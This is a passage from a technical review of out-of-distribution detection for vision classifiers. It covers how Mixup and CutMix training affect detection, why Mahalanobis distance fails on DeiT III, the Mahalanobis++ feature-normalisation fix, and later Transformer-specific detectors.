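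$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The first part of the AUROC compares outliers with correctly classified ID images, and the second compares them with misclassified ones. For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues found averages of 90.7% and 67.7%. The second is lower because classifiers often assign low confidence to images they misclassify. If both values stayed the same, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would raise the AUROC from 85.2% to 86.3%. For KNN, the two values are 89.1% and 84.0%, so the same improvement in accuracy would add only about a quarter of a point. A change in the training recipe can easily have a larger effect than this.

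Müller and Hein found a correlation of 0.88, but it holds for one score, and their models trained only on ImageNet-1k all share one basic recipe. Within this family, more augmentation and regularisation improved the whole network. Krumpl and colleagues, by contrast, compared quite different recipes, some of which raise accuracy in ways that also distort the scores.

Even within the Augreg family, a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Of the 13 ImageNet-21k models with the smaller weight decay and the smaller learning rate, the five that passed all unit tests with the Mahalanobis distance averaged 82.1% accuracy, while the eight that failed at least one averaged 83.7%. The most accurate of the 13 models failed 13 of the 17 tests.

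Krumpl and colleagues also found that the choice of model explained 9.7% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of detector 7.1%, while the interaction between them explained 21.1%. Detectors that reshape activations, such as ReAct and SCALE, did much worse on the most accurate models, while GEN did only slightly worse. SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 models, so the best detector on average can still be a poor choice for a model trained with a modern recipe.

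### Are Mixup and CutMix to blame?

Krumpl and colleagues trace much of the decline to Mixup and CutMix, the two augmentations that combine different images. The table compares some of their ResNet-50 models. AutoAugment and AugMix alter training images without combining different ones. "TorchVision 2" is a modern recipe that uses Mixup, CutMix and several other techniques. The third column gives the average FPR95 over all detectors and datasets, and the last two give FPR95 on iNaturalist.

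| Training | Accuracy | Average FPR95 | MaxLogit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 42.1 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5 | 40.2 | – | – |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 40.8 | – | – |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 52.9 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 58.9 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 62.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

AutoAugment, AugMix and Mixup raised accuracy by about the same amount, but only Mixup made detection much worse, so augmentation in general is not the problem. TorchVision 2 raised accuracy by almost five points, but with it ReAct, previously an excellent detector, accepted nearly nine out of ten outliers as in-distribution.

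The labels may explain why mixing is different. If Mixup blends 60% of a dog with 40% of a bus, the network has to learn to output probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which it can only do by keeping the two logits close together. It may then keep its logits lower on unmixed ID images too, which would bring them closer to the logits of outliers. Consistent with this, the largest logits of ID images and outliers overlapped more with Mixup and CutMix, and the features became smaller and varied in fewer directions. Distance-based scores such as KNN degraded less than scores that depend on large activations.

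This could matter for DeiT, which uses both techniques heavily. Touvron and colleagues found that DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.8% without them. Mixing might also be part of the "unidentified ingredient" that Galil and colleagues were looking for. DeiT and DeiT III both rely on it, while the leading group includes the SAM models, which are trained without strong augmentation. But the recipes differ in many other ways, and several of the leading models were also pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

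The evidence is less clear for Transformers than for ResNet-50. In an appendix, Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViT-B/16 models trained only on ImageNet-1k, one of them a DeiT. These models were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection, and distance-based scores again held up better than methods that reshape activations. Four models are too few to separate the effect of mixing from that of the rest of their training recipes.

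Other results conflict with the idea that mixing is harmful. In the comparison of 44 classifiers, DeiT III-B trained only on ImageNet-1k did almost five points better with MSP than an Augreg ViT-B/16 trained on the same data. Among the 54 Augreg models, the best Mahalanobis result on NINCO, 28.5%, came from a model trained with the strongest augmentation.

Kuang and Wong credit augmentation with improving OOD detection. They compared two small DeiT III models using MSP. The one trained only on ImageNet-1k was less accurate than the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k (81.3% against 82.7%), but its average AUPR-out over five OOD datasets was 3.3 points higher. Both models used CutMix, and only the better detector also used Mixup. The comparison shows that a Transformer trained with both techniques can detect OOD inputs better than a more accurate one from the same family. It does not show that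 Mixup helped, because the better detector also had more aggressive cropping, a different loss and a different training schedule.

A proper test would train DeiT with and without Mixup and CutMix and compare the two models using both MSP and a distance-based score. The model without them would be about six points less accurate, so the test would also need a third model, trained with both techniques but stopped early at the same lower accuracy.

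## Why does Mahalanobis distance work on some ViTs and fail on DeiT III?

The Augreg ViT-B/16 and DeiT III-B have the same architecture and pretraining dataset, ImageNet-21k, and DeiT III-B is the more accurate classifier (86.7% against 84.5%). Yet the Mahalanobis distance has an average FPR95 of 25.7% on the Augreg model and 39.8% on DeiT III-B. The gap is wider on NINCO (31.3% against 52.5%). In 2025, Müller and Hein traced much of this gap to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary far more in DeiT III than the score assumes. Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before fitting the detector.

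The failure of Mahalanobis distance on DeiT III is relative. On DeiT III-B, it still clearly beats MSP and MaxLogit, but it does no better than GEN and accepts several kinds of synthetic image that any detector should reject.

### Three checks of the Gaussian assumption

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein checked both assumptions in three ways.

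**Feature norms.** The norm of a feature vector h is its length, ‖h‖. In a Gaussian with many dimensions the norm hardly varies, because it adds up many small contributions that average out. For a class with mean μ and covariance Σ,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 = \text{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Var}\,\lVert h\rVert^2 = 2\,\text{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4\,\mu^\top\Sigma\mu$$

If all 768 features have a variance of 1 and the class mean has a squared length of 768, the squared norm averages 1,536 with a standard deviation of 68, so the norm is about 39, give or take 1. Real features vary more in some directions than in others, which lets the norm vary more. Müller and Hein therefore drew artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their norms with the real ones. For SwinV2-B, the artificial norms varied little, while the real ones had long tails and differed a lot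 from class to class. Among four ViT-B/16 models trained differently, only the Augreg model had norms roughly like those of a Gaussian.

Feature norms vary in a ViT even though the features come out of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation first gives every vector the same length (√768, or about 27.7), then multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. An image whose largest values fall in channels with large scales ends up with a longer vector.

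A quantile-quantile (QQ) plot compares sorted data with the values expected from a Gaussian, and Gaussian data fall on a straight line. Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each training feature and plotted the results along three directions in feature space. For DeiT III and SwinV2-B, the ends of the curve bent far from the line, so extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian. The Augreg ViT stayed close to the line.

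This check cannot test the two assumptions separately, because it pools the features of all classes. If every class were Gaussian but some had a larger variance than others, the pooled data would still have heavy tails.

**Class variances.** The third check compares the covariance Σ_i of each class with the shared covariance Σ. For a random direction u of length 1, the relative difference in variance is uᵀAu, where

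$$A = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_i - \Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

Müller and Hein averaged the square of this difference over all directions and classes and got 0.24 for DeiT III-B and 0.05 for the Augreg ViT-B/16. The square roots of these values give the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, which is about 49% in DeiT III-B and 22% in the Augreg model. With about 1,300 training images per class, sampling noise alone would give only about 0.0015, so even in the Augreg model the classes do not truly share one covariance.

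The deviation separates these two models well, but it is a poor guide to others. ConvNeXtV2-B has a deviation of 0.23, almost as high as DeiT III-B's, yet its average FPR95 of 25.0% is slightly better than the Augreg ViT's. Another ViT-B/16, trained with an improved version of ImageNet-21k pretraining, has a deviation of only 0.12 but an FPR95 of 47.1%. Unequal class variances may well contribute, but they can't be the main reason some models do badly.

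### How short feature vectors hide outliers

Müller and Hein provide more direct evidence for the role of the norm. On SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not they were outliers. Müller and Hein then multiplied the features of the NINCO images by a constant and left those of the ImageNet images unchanged. The detector rejected every outlier when they doubled the NINCO features and accepted every outlier when they halved them, although neither change affects the features' direction. It accepted every outlier even when the constant was zero, which moves them all to the origin.

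The formula for the distance explains this behaviour. Write a feature vector as h = tu, where t is its length and u its direction. Then

$$d_c(tu) = t^2\, u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u - 2t\, u^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

As t shrinks, both terms that contain the direction vanish, leaving only the distance from the origin to the class mean. If this distance is below the detector's threshold for at least one class, the detector accepts every sufficiently short vector, regardless of what the image shows. For large t, the first term dominates and the distance grows quickly.

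The origin can be close to a class mean in Mahalanobis distance because all classes share one covariance matrix, Σ. Classes whose features vary widely in length inflate Σ, which shrinks every distance, including the distance from the origin to the mean of a class with short features.

Müller and Hein found that black and single-colour images have small feature norms in most of the models they examined, which helps to explain why Mahalanobis detectors fail so many of the unit tests. They suggest that an image with little variation in colour produces small activations throughout the network, and therefore a small feature norm. This cannot fully explain the small norms in a ViT, because layer normalisation removes the overall scale of the activations just before the classifier. The norm can then be small only if the largest activations fall in channels with small learned scales, or if the learned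 shift partly cancels them.

Small norms explain less about the detector's failures on photographs. The NINCO images often had larger norms than the ImageNet images, which should make them easier to detect. Some outlier photographs have small norms, and on SwinV2-B the detector consistently accepted those. But the threshold probably matters too. Familiar images with large norms also get large distances, so the threshold has to be looser to accept 95% of familiar images. On SwinV2-B, the 5% that the detector rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. If rejections were spread evenly, about 900 classes would have at least one. After normalisation the number rose to 728, so the rejections were still uneven, but less so.

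### A worked example

Two features are enough to show how the norm can override the direction. Take a class with mean (5, 0) and a covariance of 25 times the identity matrix, so that the standard deviation is 5 in every direction. The vector (15, 0) points exactly the same way as the class mean but is three times as long. The vector (0, 1) is short and at a right angle to the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

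$$d(15,0) = \frac{10^2}{25} = 4, \qquad d(0,1) = \frac{5^2 + 1^2}{25} = 1.04$$

The detector therefore treats the vector with the wrong direction as the more familiar one.

Mahalanobis++ replaces each feature vector h by h/‖h‖, for training and test images alike, and then estimates the class means and the covariance again. The two vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the original class was Gaussian, its rescaled features have a mean of about (0.56, 0) and variances of about 0.30 and 0.39. The new distances are

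$$d(1,0) \approx \frac{0.44^2}{0.30} \approx 0.7, \qquad d(0,1) \approx \frac{0.56^2}{0.30} + \frac{1^2}{0.39} \approx 3.6$$

The order has reversed, and the vector with the right direction is now the more familiar one.

On real features, rescaling also brought the distributions closer to the score's assumptions. The QQ plots moved towards the straight line, and the variance deviation fell from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT III-B and from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B, but stayed at 0.05 for the Augreg ViT.

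### Results on 44 models

Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 over 44 ImageNet classifiers from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped 41 of them. About one point of this drop comes from one unusual ResNet-50, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. The table shows results for some of the Transformers.

| Model | Five sets, plain | Five sets, normalised | NINCO, plain | NINCO, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
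| Augreg ViT-B/16, 21k | 25.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| Augreg ViT-L/16, 21k | 21.0 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| "augreg2" ViT-B/16, 21k | 54.2 | 38.2 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| DeiT III-S, 21k | 50.2 | 42.4 | 62.4 | 50.8 |
| DeiT III-B, 21k | 39.8 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| DeiT III-L, 21k | 34.9 | 30.1 | 42.0 | 33.9 |
| DeiT III-B, 1k only | 51.5 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| SwinV2-B, 21k | 41.6 | 26.7 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
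| **Mean of 44 models** | **42.5** | **34.9** | **53.8** | **42.9** |

Normalisation improved every DeiT III model, but none caught up with the Augreg model of the same size. If each Base model uses whichever version of the score works better for it, normalisation closes about half of the gap between DeiT III-B and the Augreg ViT-B/16 on the five test sets, and almost two thirds on NINCO. The rest of the gap must come from the directions of the features, which normalisation doesn't change.

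The Augreg models in the first two rows got slightly worse with normalisation. Their norms already varied little and had no visible relationship with the Mahalanobis score, so there was nothing to correct. But the small ViT-S/16, also an Augreg model, improved from 36.7% to 31.7%.

The third row is the most informative because augreg2 and the Augreg ViT-B/16 started from the same pretrained checkpoint but were fine-tuned with different learning rates and augmentation. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate (85.1%), but its norms vary much more and its FPR95 with the plain Mahalanobis distance is more than twice as high. Fine-tuning can therefore ruin features that would otherwise suit this score, which is consistent with how a large learning rate harmed the other Augreg checkpoints. Müller and Hein do not determine which part of the recipe keeps the norms stable, and nobody has shown whether DeiT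 III fails because of its pretraining, its fine-tuning or both.

Normalisation also helps with smaller images. On CIFAR-100, it improved all eight networks in the study. It lowered the FPR95 of a ViT-S/16 from 25.5% to 18.6%, and that of DeiT III-S from 42.0% to 31.7%.

### Failed unit tests

Normalisation helped most with the synthetic images. Across the 39 models that Müller and Hein list, the average number of failed unit tests fell from 9.1 to 3.3 out of 17, and the number of models that passed every test rose from 4 to 19. SwinV2-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining went from ten failures to none, and a ViT-B/16 with CLIP pretraining went from fourteen to none.

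DeiT III improved less. Among the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the Base model's failed tests fell from 6 to 3 and the Small model's from 17 to 11. The Base model trained only on ImageNet-1k got worse, going from 14 failures to 15.

Small norms cannot explain these remaining failures, because rescaling gives all vectors the same length. In DeiT III-B trained on ImageNet-1k, plain colours and noise must produce features that point in a similar direction to those of in-distribution images. ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1k has the same problem, with 15 failures after normalisation, whereas the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k has none. The unit tests are still worth running on DeiT III models with Mahalanobis++.

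### Comparison with ViM and relative Mahalanobis

The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are the strongest competitors among the older scores. The relative distance can also use normalised features.

| Score | 44 models, five sets | 44 models, NINCO | DeiT III-B 21k, five sets | DeiT III-B 21k, NINCO | DeiT III-B 1k, five sets | DeiT III-B 1k, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 52.5 | 51.5 | 63.7 |
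| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 46.7 | 57.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 49.2 | 37.9 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 58.9 |
| Relative, normalised | 38.9 | 43.2 | 32.7 | 38.3 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 54.9 | 41.1 | 55.3 | 44.7 | 59.7 |

Mahalanobis++ had the best average over the five sets and was the best score tested on 30 of the 44 models. Normalisation helped the relative Mahalanobis distance less, probably because that score already subtracts a second distance that also grows with the norm, which cancels part of the norm's effect.

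The two normalised scores are practically tied on the hand-checked NINCO images, but the relative version is four points better for DeiT III-B trained on ImageNet-1k. Although ViM narrowly has the best average across the five sets for that model, it is 6.5 points behind the normalised relative distance on NINCO. The normalised relative distance therefore looks like the safer choice for DeiT III models without ImageNet-21k pretraining, while either version works for the other models.

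### What normalisation discards

Dividing a feature vector by its norm removes its length, so two images whose features point in the same direction get the same score. Length was apparently useful on the larger Augreg models, which lost between two and three points without it.

Some earlier methods used the feature norm itself to detect outliers, assuming that outliers have shorter feature vectors than familiar images. Müller and Hein found that this holds for noise but often not for photographs, so the norm alone is not reliable evidence of an outlier.

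There is also a middle course between keeping the norm and discarding it. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each vector by a power of its norm:

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}}$$

The new length is ‖h‖^(1−β). With β = 0 the features stay as they are, and with β = 1 the method is Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, a vector that was four times as long as another becomes only twice as long. A negative β increases the differences in length.

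Janiak and colleagues tested values of β between −2 and 2 and found that the best value varied widely across models and OOD datasets. They also propose a way to choose β without OOD images. For each candidate value, they estimate how many directions the features vary in locally and how quickly the variance within classes falls off from one direction to the next. They multiply these estimates and look for a turning point in the product as β changes.

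### Does later work support the fix?

Later results agree that normalisation helps on average, but they disagree about how much. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, tested a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B on the same five OOD datasets. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 62.9% to 47.4%, and ViM reached 54.7%. Janiak and colleagues found a much smaller gain on 12 Transformers:

| Score | ViT-B, 21k | DeiT III-B, 21k | DeiT III-B, 1k only | Average of 12 |
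|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (β = 0) | 35.7 | 37.6 | 43.3 | 37.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ (β = 1) | 38.7 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 36.0 |
| β chosen for each model | 35.8 | 35.5 | 43.2 | 35.3 |
| ViM | 36.1 | 37.5 | 47.2 | 38.2 |

The choice of models explains some of the difference, since this group contains no Swin Transformers or ConvNeXts, which gained a lot in the larger comparison. But results for similar models also differ. DeiT III-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining gained seven points in one study and two in the other, perhaps because the checkpoints or image processing differed. In both studies, DeiT III improved and the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k got worse.

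Janiak and colleagues conclude that no fixed normalisation suits every model. Their results support this, and their rule for choosing β avoided almost all of the loss on the ViT. But choosing β for each model improved the average by only 0.7 points over Mahalanobis++, and it requires refitting the features for a range of values.

Other researchers have added to the normalised score. Kim and Yoon use the distances to all the class means. A familiar image is usually close to one mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot, while an outlier tends to be moderately far from every mean. Their score, MahaVar, rewards a large variance of these distances:

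$$S_{\text{MahaVar}} = -\min_c d_c + \alpha\,\text{Var}_c(d_c)$$

This lowered the average FPR95 on Kim and Yoon's three models from 47.4% to 44.7%. AUROC rose by 1.2 points on the ResNet-50 and the Swin-B but only 0.3 on the ViT-B. They attribute the smaller gain to ViT-B having only 768 features. Their theory assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, which requires at least 999 dimensions for 1,000 classes. DeiT III-B also has 768 features, so it may gain little as well. Unlike Mahalanobis++, the method needs some OOD images to set α.

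Ranked Activation Shift also gives every feature vector the same length. Guglielmo and Masana combined it with the Mahalanobis distance and got a slightly lower average FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ on the three ImageNet models they tested: 22.1% versus 24.3% on a ConvNeXt-B, 37.6% versus 38.9% on a Swin Transformer, and 48.9% versus 52.0% on a ResNet-50. The comparison includes no ViT or DeiT III.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They accept that normalisation fixes much of the Mahalanobis distance's problem on ImageNet. But on ViTs fine-tuned on CIFAR and a small version of ImageNet, they found that the best scores were mainly those that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the usual subspace, as ViM's residual does. This conflicts with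 Müller and Hein's CIFAR-100 results, where Mahalanobis++ beat ViM on every network. The two studies use different training methods and measures of success, so neither result refutes the other.

Some researchers now routinely normalise features. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) does so to find abnormal tissue in microscope images, citing the varying norms of ViT features. It measures the distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest class, which allows a separate threshold for each class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) calls normalisation crucial because the covariance matrix can be numerically unstable when the features vary much more in some directions than in others. Normalising each vector does not by itself even out this variation, so the method also adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance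 matrix.

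## What is gained by designing the detector around the Transformer?

Mahalanobis++ uses one vector per image, the final class token, and also works on convolutional networks. A detector designed for a Transformer can also use the class token at each of a dozen or more layers, the attention weights, which show how tokens exchange information, or an extra input token beside the patches. Several groups have built such detectors, or added training that makes the final features easier to score. The clearest gains so far are on CLIP models. On supervised ViTs, the gains are small or come from comparisons with weak baselines, and in the one study that included normalised Mahalanobis distance, that score had a better average than the proposed method.

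### CIDER: tight classes, far apart

CIDER replaces cross-entropy with a loss that packs each class tightly and spreads the classes out. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, developed it for ResNets. A small extra network, the projection head, turns the features of each image into a vector z of length 1. Each class has a prototype μ_c, also of length 1, which is a moving average of the vectors of its training images. The loss is L_dis + λL_comp, with

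$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z\cdot\mu_y/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(z\cdot\mu_c/\tau)}, \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{c}\; \log\; \operatorname*{mean}_{k\neq c}\; \exp(\mu_c\cdot\mu_k/\tau)$$

Here y is the image's own class, and training averages L_comp over the images.

The compactness loss L_comp is ordinary cross-entropy with cosine similarities as logits, divided by a temperature τ of 0.1. By itself, it does little to keep classes apart. If two prototypes are 60° apart and an image lies exactly on the right one, its logits are 10 and 5 and its loss is only 0.007, so training can barely reduce it further. The dispersion loss L_dis for the same prototypes is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and it falls to 0 when they are at a right angle. Ming and colleagues expect outliers to lie between the known classes, as a fox might lie between cats and dogs, so a wider gap should make the fox easier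 to detect.

CIDER needs labelled ID images for training but no outliers, and it uses the KNN score for detection. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, its average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 46.9%, compared with 60.2% for KNN on features from an older contrastive loss. Its average AUROC was only 1.5 points higher, and its AUROC on the Places365 scenes was lower.

In *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection* (2023), Jouet, Duhart and colleagues applied the same loss to pretrained ViTs from the torchvision library. They fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-10 with CIDER, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on its normalised features. The table gives their AUROC on SVHN, a set of house-number images and the only OOD set for which they print results for a ViT with CIDER.

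| Score | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16 with CIDER | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.0 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| MaxLogit | 97.2 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Energy | 97.3 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.9 | 97.5 | 97.0 |

CIDER helped the Large model with every score, but the smaller ViT-B/16 did as well without it when scored with MaxLogit or energy. The gain with the Mahalanobis distance is also smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline, because a second table in the same paper gives 92.6% for the plain ViT-L/16. The rise from 2.5% to 97.5% that Jouet and colleagues highlight for this score starts from a ResNet-18 that ranked nearly every house number as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images. CIDER made all the other scores worse on that ResNet.

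House numbers are an easy far-OOD test for a CIFAR-10 model, so they are a poor test of whether spreading the classes helps, because the fox argument concerns near-OOD images. Jouet and colleagues noticed that their ResNets' performance fell on the OOD sets most similar to CIFAR-10. They left out both the nearest-neighbour score that CIDER was designed for and a normalised Mahalanobis baseline. They say it is too early to draw conclusions about the method.

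### PViT: one model's predictions as input to another

The Prior-augmented Vision Transformer (PViT) takes an image together with another classifier's prediction for that image. Zhang, Chen and Mihaylova (2024), in *PViT*, call the other classifier the prior model. Its class probabilities go through a learned matrix W, which turns them into a single token of the same width as the patch tokens:

$$t_{\text{prior}} = \alpha\, W\, \text{softmax}(\ell_{\text{prior}})$$

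The factor α, set to 0.1, limits how much attention the prior token attracts. PViT is small, with 12 layers, a width of 384 and roughly 14 million weights in those layers. It trains for 20 epochs on the labelled ID images with ordinary cross-entropy and without outliers. On ID images, it should learn to match the prior model's predictions. On an outlier, the patches and the prior token may indicate different classes, and the score is meant to detect this disagreement.

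The score multiplies PViT's energy score by a guidance term G. With q for the prior model's probabilities and ŷ for the class that PViT predicts,

$$S_{\text{PGE}} = S_{\text{energy}} \cdot G, \qquad G = -\log q_{\hat{y}}$$

As printed, this formula raises the score when PViT and the prior model disagree, although a high score is supposed to mean that the image is familiar. Suppose that the energy score is 10 and PViT predicts "bus". If the prior model gives "bus" a probability of 0.9, G is about 0.1 and the score is about 1. If that probability is only 0.1, G is 2.3 and the score is 23. The published results are far better than chance, so the code presumably reverses the sign. But reversing the sign of the whole product would make a higher energy score indicate a less familiar image, which is not the intention either.

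The same problem affects the main evidence for the prior token. Zhang and colleagues compared the prior model's predictions with those of an ordinary ViT without the token. With cross-entropy as the guidance term, the mean AUROC was between 18% and 19%, and they conclude that the token is crucial. But the printed formula would produce an AUROC that far below 50%, and reversing the score would give about 81%. That is still well below PViT's results, but the gap is much smaller than the one in the table. The table also lists identical figures for two different prior models, which is almost certainly an error.

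The main results are for ImageNet-1k classifiers, with FPR95 averaged over the five OpenOOD datasets and two scene datasets. "Distance" means the guidance term is the Euclidean distance between the two models' outputs.

| Prior model | MSP | Mahalanobis | ViM | PViT, cross-entropy | PViT, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 43.6 | – | 88.3 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| ViT with SWAG weights | 67.3 | 54.1 | 52.0 | 34.0 | 31.2 |

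With the ordinary ViT-B/16, PViT was 3.5 points better or 2.5 points worse than MSP, depending on the guidance term. ViM's FPR95 of 88.3% is close to guessing. In Müller and Hein's comparison, ViM averaged 26.9% on an Augreg ViT-B/16, almost 20 points better than MSP. Different weights and test sets can explain some of that difference but probably not all of it, so the ViM baseline may be faulty.

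The gain looks much larger with SWAG weights, which come from pretraining on images with hashtags. On NINCO, however, the best PViT variant on each metric had a lower FPR95 than ViM (37.4% against 42.5%) but also a lower AUROC (90.8% against 91.9%). Neither comparison includes normalised features. When CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset and a ViT was the prior model, PViT did worse than ViM, with an FPR95 of 65.0% against 49.4%, and its accuracy was four points lower than the prior model's. Every test image also has to pass through both networks.

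### Scores from intermediate layers

The remaining detectors do not change the classifier's weights. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) asked whether earlier layers contain information that is missing from the last layer. Their main model is CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The baseline score, maximum concept matching (MCM), takes the cosine similarity between the final class token and each class name, applies a softmax and keeps the largest value.

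Their method does the same at several layers. It sends the class token of an intermediate layer through CLIP's existing final projection, as if that layer were the last, and computes the MCM score there. The detector's score is the average over a chosen set of layers C:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\ell \in C} S^{(\ell)}_{\text{MCM}}(x)$$

Choosing the layers requires unlabelled ID images but no outliers. The set always includes the last layer and has at most five members, which leaves 562 possibilities for a 12-layer network. For each set, the method computes the entropy of a histogram of the ID scores. It keeps the set with the lowest entropy, whose ID scores are the most concentrated. This is only a rule of thumb, because a score that gave every image the same value would have the lowest possible entropy but detect nothing. In the reported tests, though, sets with low entropy tended to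 have a lower FPR95.

The table shows FPR95 for CLIP ViT-B/16 with the ImageNet-1k class names.

| OOD set | Last layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.7 | 16.0 |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.4 | 45.6 |
| Places (scenes) | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Textures | 57.3 | 25.5 |
| NINCO | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| SSB-hard | 90.5 | 82.8 |

The gains are large on most sets, including both near-OOD sets, but results on SUN got worse. The strongest baseline on the first four sets combines SeTAR and GL-MCM, two other training-free methods for CLIP. Its average FPR95 was 33.1%, compared with 30.7% for the selected layers. On NINCO, the best competitor was SeTAR, with an FPR95 of 70.2%. The benefit was even larger with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, but almost absent with the bigger ViT-L/14, where the average FPR95 went from 37.2% to 37.1%.

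Meza De la Jara and colleagues ran the same analysis on other networks, using MSP and the trained classification layer where there was one. Results for supervised ViTs barely changed. DINOv2, a ViT pretrained without labels, improved, but less reliably than CLIP. In supervised models, predictions stay close to uniform until the last few layers, so the earlier layers add nearly the same small number to every image's score and leave the ranking unchanged. The classification layer was trained only on final class tokens, so a distance fitted separately at each layer might still help a supervised ViT. The study includes no Mahalanobis baseline.

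Their theoretical explanation is partly mistaken in stating that averaging over layers makes the expected gap between ID and OOD scores larger than the gap at the best single layer. The expected gap after averaging is just the mean of the layers' gaps, so two layers with gaps of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.2. Any improvement over the best single layer has to come from how the scores scatter around their means.

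Even the improved CLIP detector performs far worse than a good supervised one on near-OOD images. The Augreg ViT-B/16 reached an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO with the plain Mahalanobis distance, less than half of CLIP's 66.7%. CLIP is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it wasn't trained on ImageNet-1k, but a user with labelled ImageNet images has little reason to start from CLIP's class names.

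### A sparse description of the class token

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, stay with the final class token but rewrite it in a different form. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, which researchers more often use to interpret language models. It describes each input with a few active units out of a large number, in the hope that each unit then stands for something more specific than a single feature does. The detector works as follows:

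1. Train the autoencoder on the class tokens of the ID training images. It expands the 768 numbers to 7,680 units, sets all but the 128 largest to zero and reconstructs the class token from those. This took 17 minutes on one graphics card.
2. For each class, average the unit activations over its training images. The result is the class's *activation profile*.
3. For a new image, let the ViT predict a class and select the 15% of units that are strongest in that class's profile, which is 1,152 units.
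4. Rescale the image's activations on these units to sum to 1, giving P, and do the same for the profile, giving Q.
5. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, where a high value means "strange":

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i} P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

With three units and a profile of Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an image with the same proportions scores 0, and one with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) scores 0.27. Oh and colleagues motivate the score by noting that misclassified outliers activate the important units of their predicted class, but more weakly than real members do and in flatter proportions. Step 4 keeps only the proportions, so an outlier with activations of (2.5, 1.5, 1) scores 0, the same as a familiar image with (5, 3, 2).

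The main test used the five OpenOOD sets and a ViT-B/16 with 81.1% accuracy. The paper does not state the network's pretraining data. The new score had an average FPR95 of 41.0%, against 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 44.4% for the plain one, but its AUROC was slightly lower than that of the relative distance (87.3% against 87.6%). The energy score's results exactly match those in Guglielmo and Masana's test of Ranked Activation Shift, so the two studies almost certainly used the same network. Ranked Activation Shift had an FPR95 of 55.2% on it, so even the plain Mahalanobis distance is a much stronger competitor there than any method that edits activations for the energy score.

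Oh and colleagues tried twelve combinations of autoencoder size and number of active units and adopted the one with the lowest FPR95 on the test sets, so the 41.0% is probably a little too low. On a Swin Transformer, their method's lead over the relative Mahalanobis distance shrank to 0.3 points. On a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, ViM was five points better than their method (40.2% against 45.4%).

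The per-set results on DINOv2 average 36.1%, the best of the three ImageNet networks. But the paper reports no other detection score on DINOv2, so the improvement over the supervised ViT may come entirely from better features.

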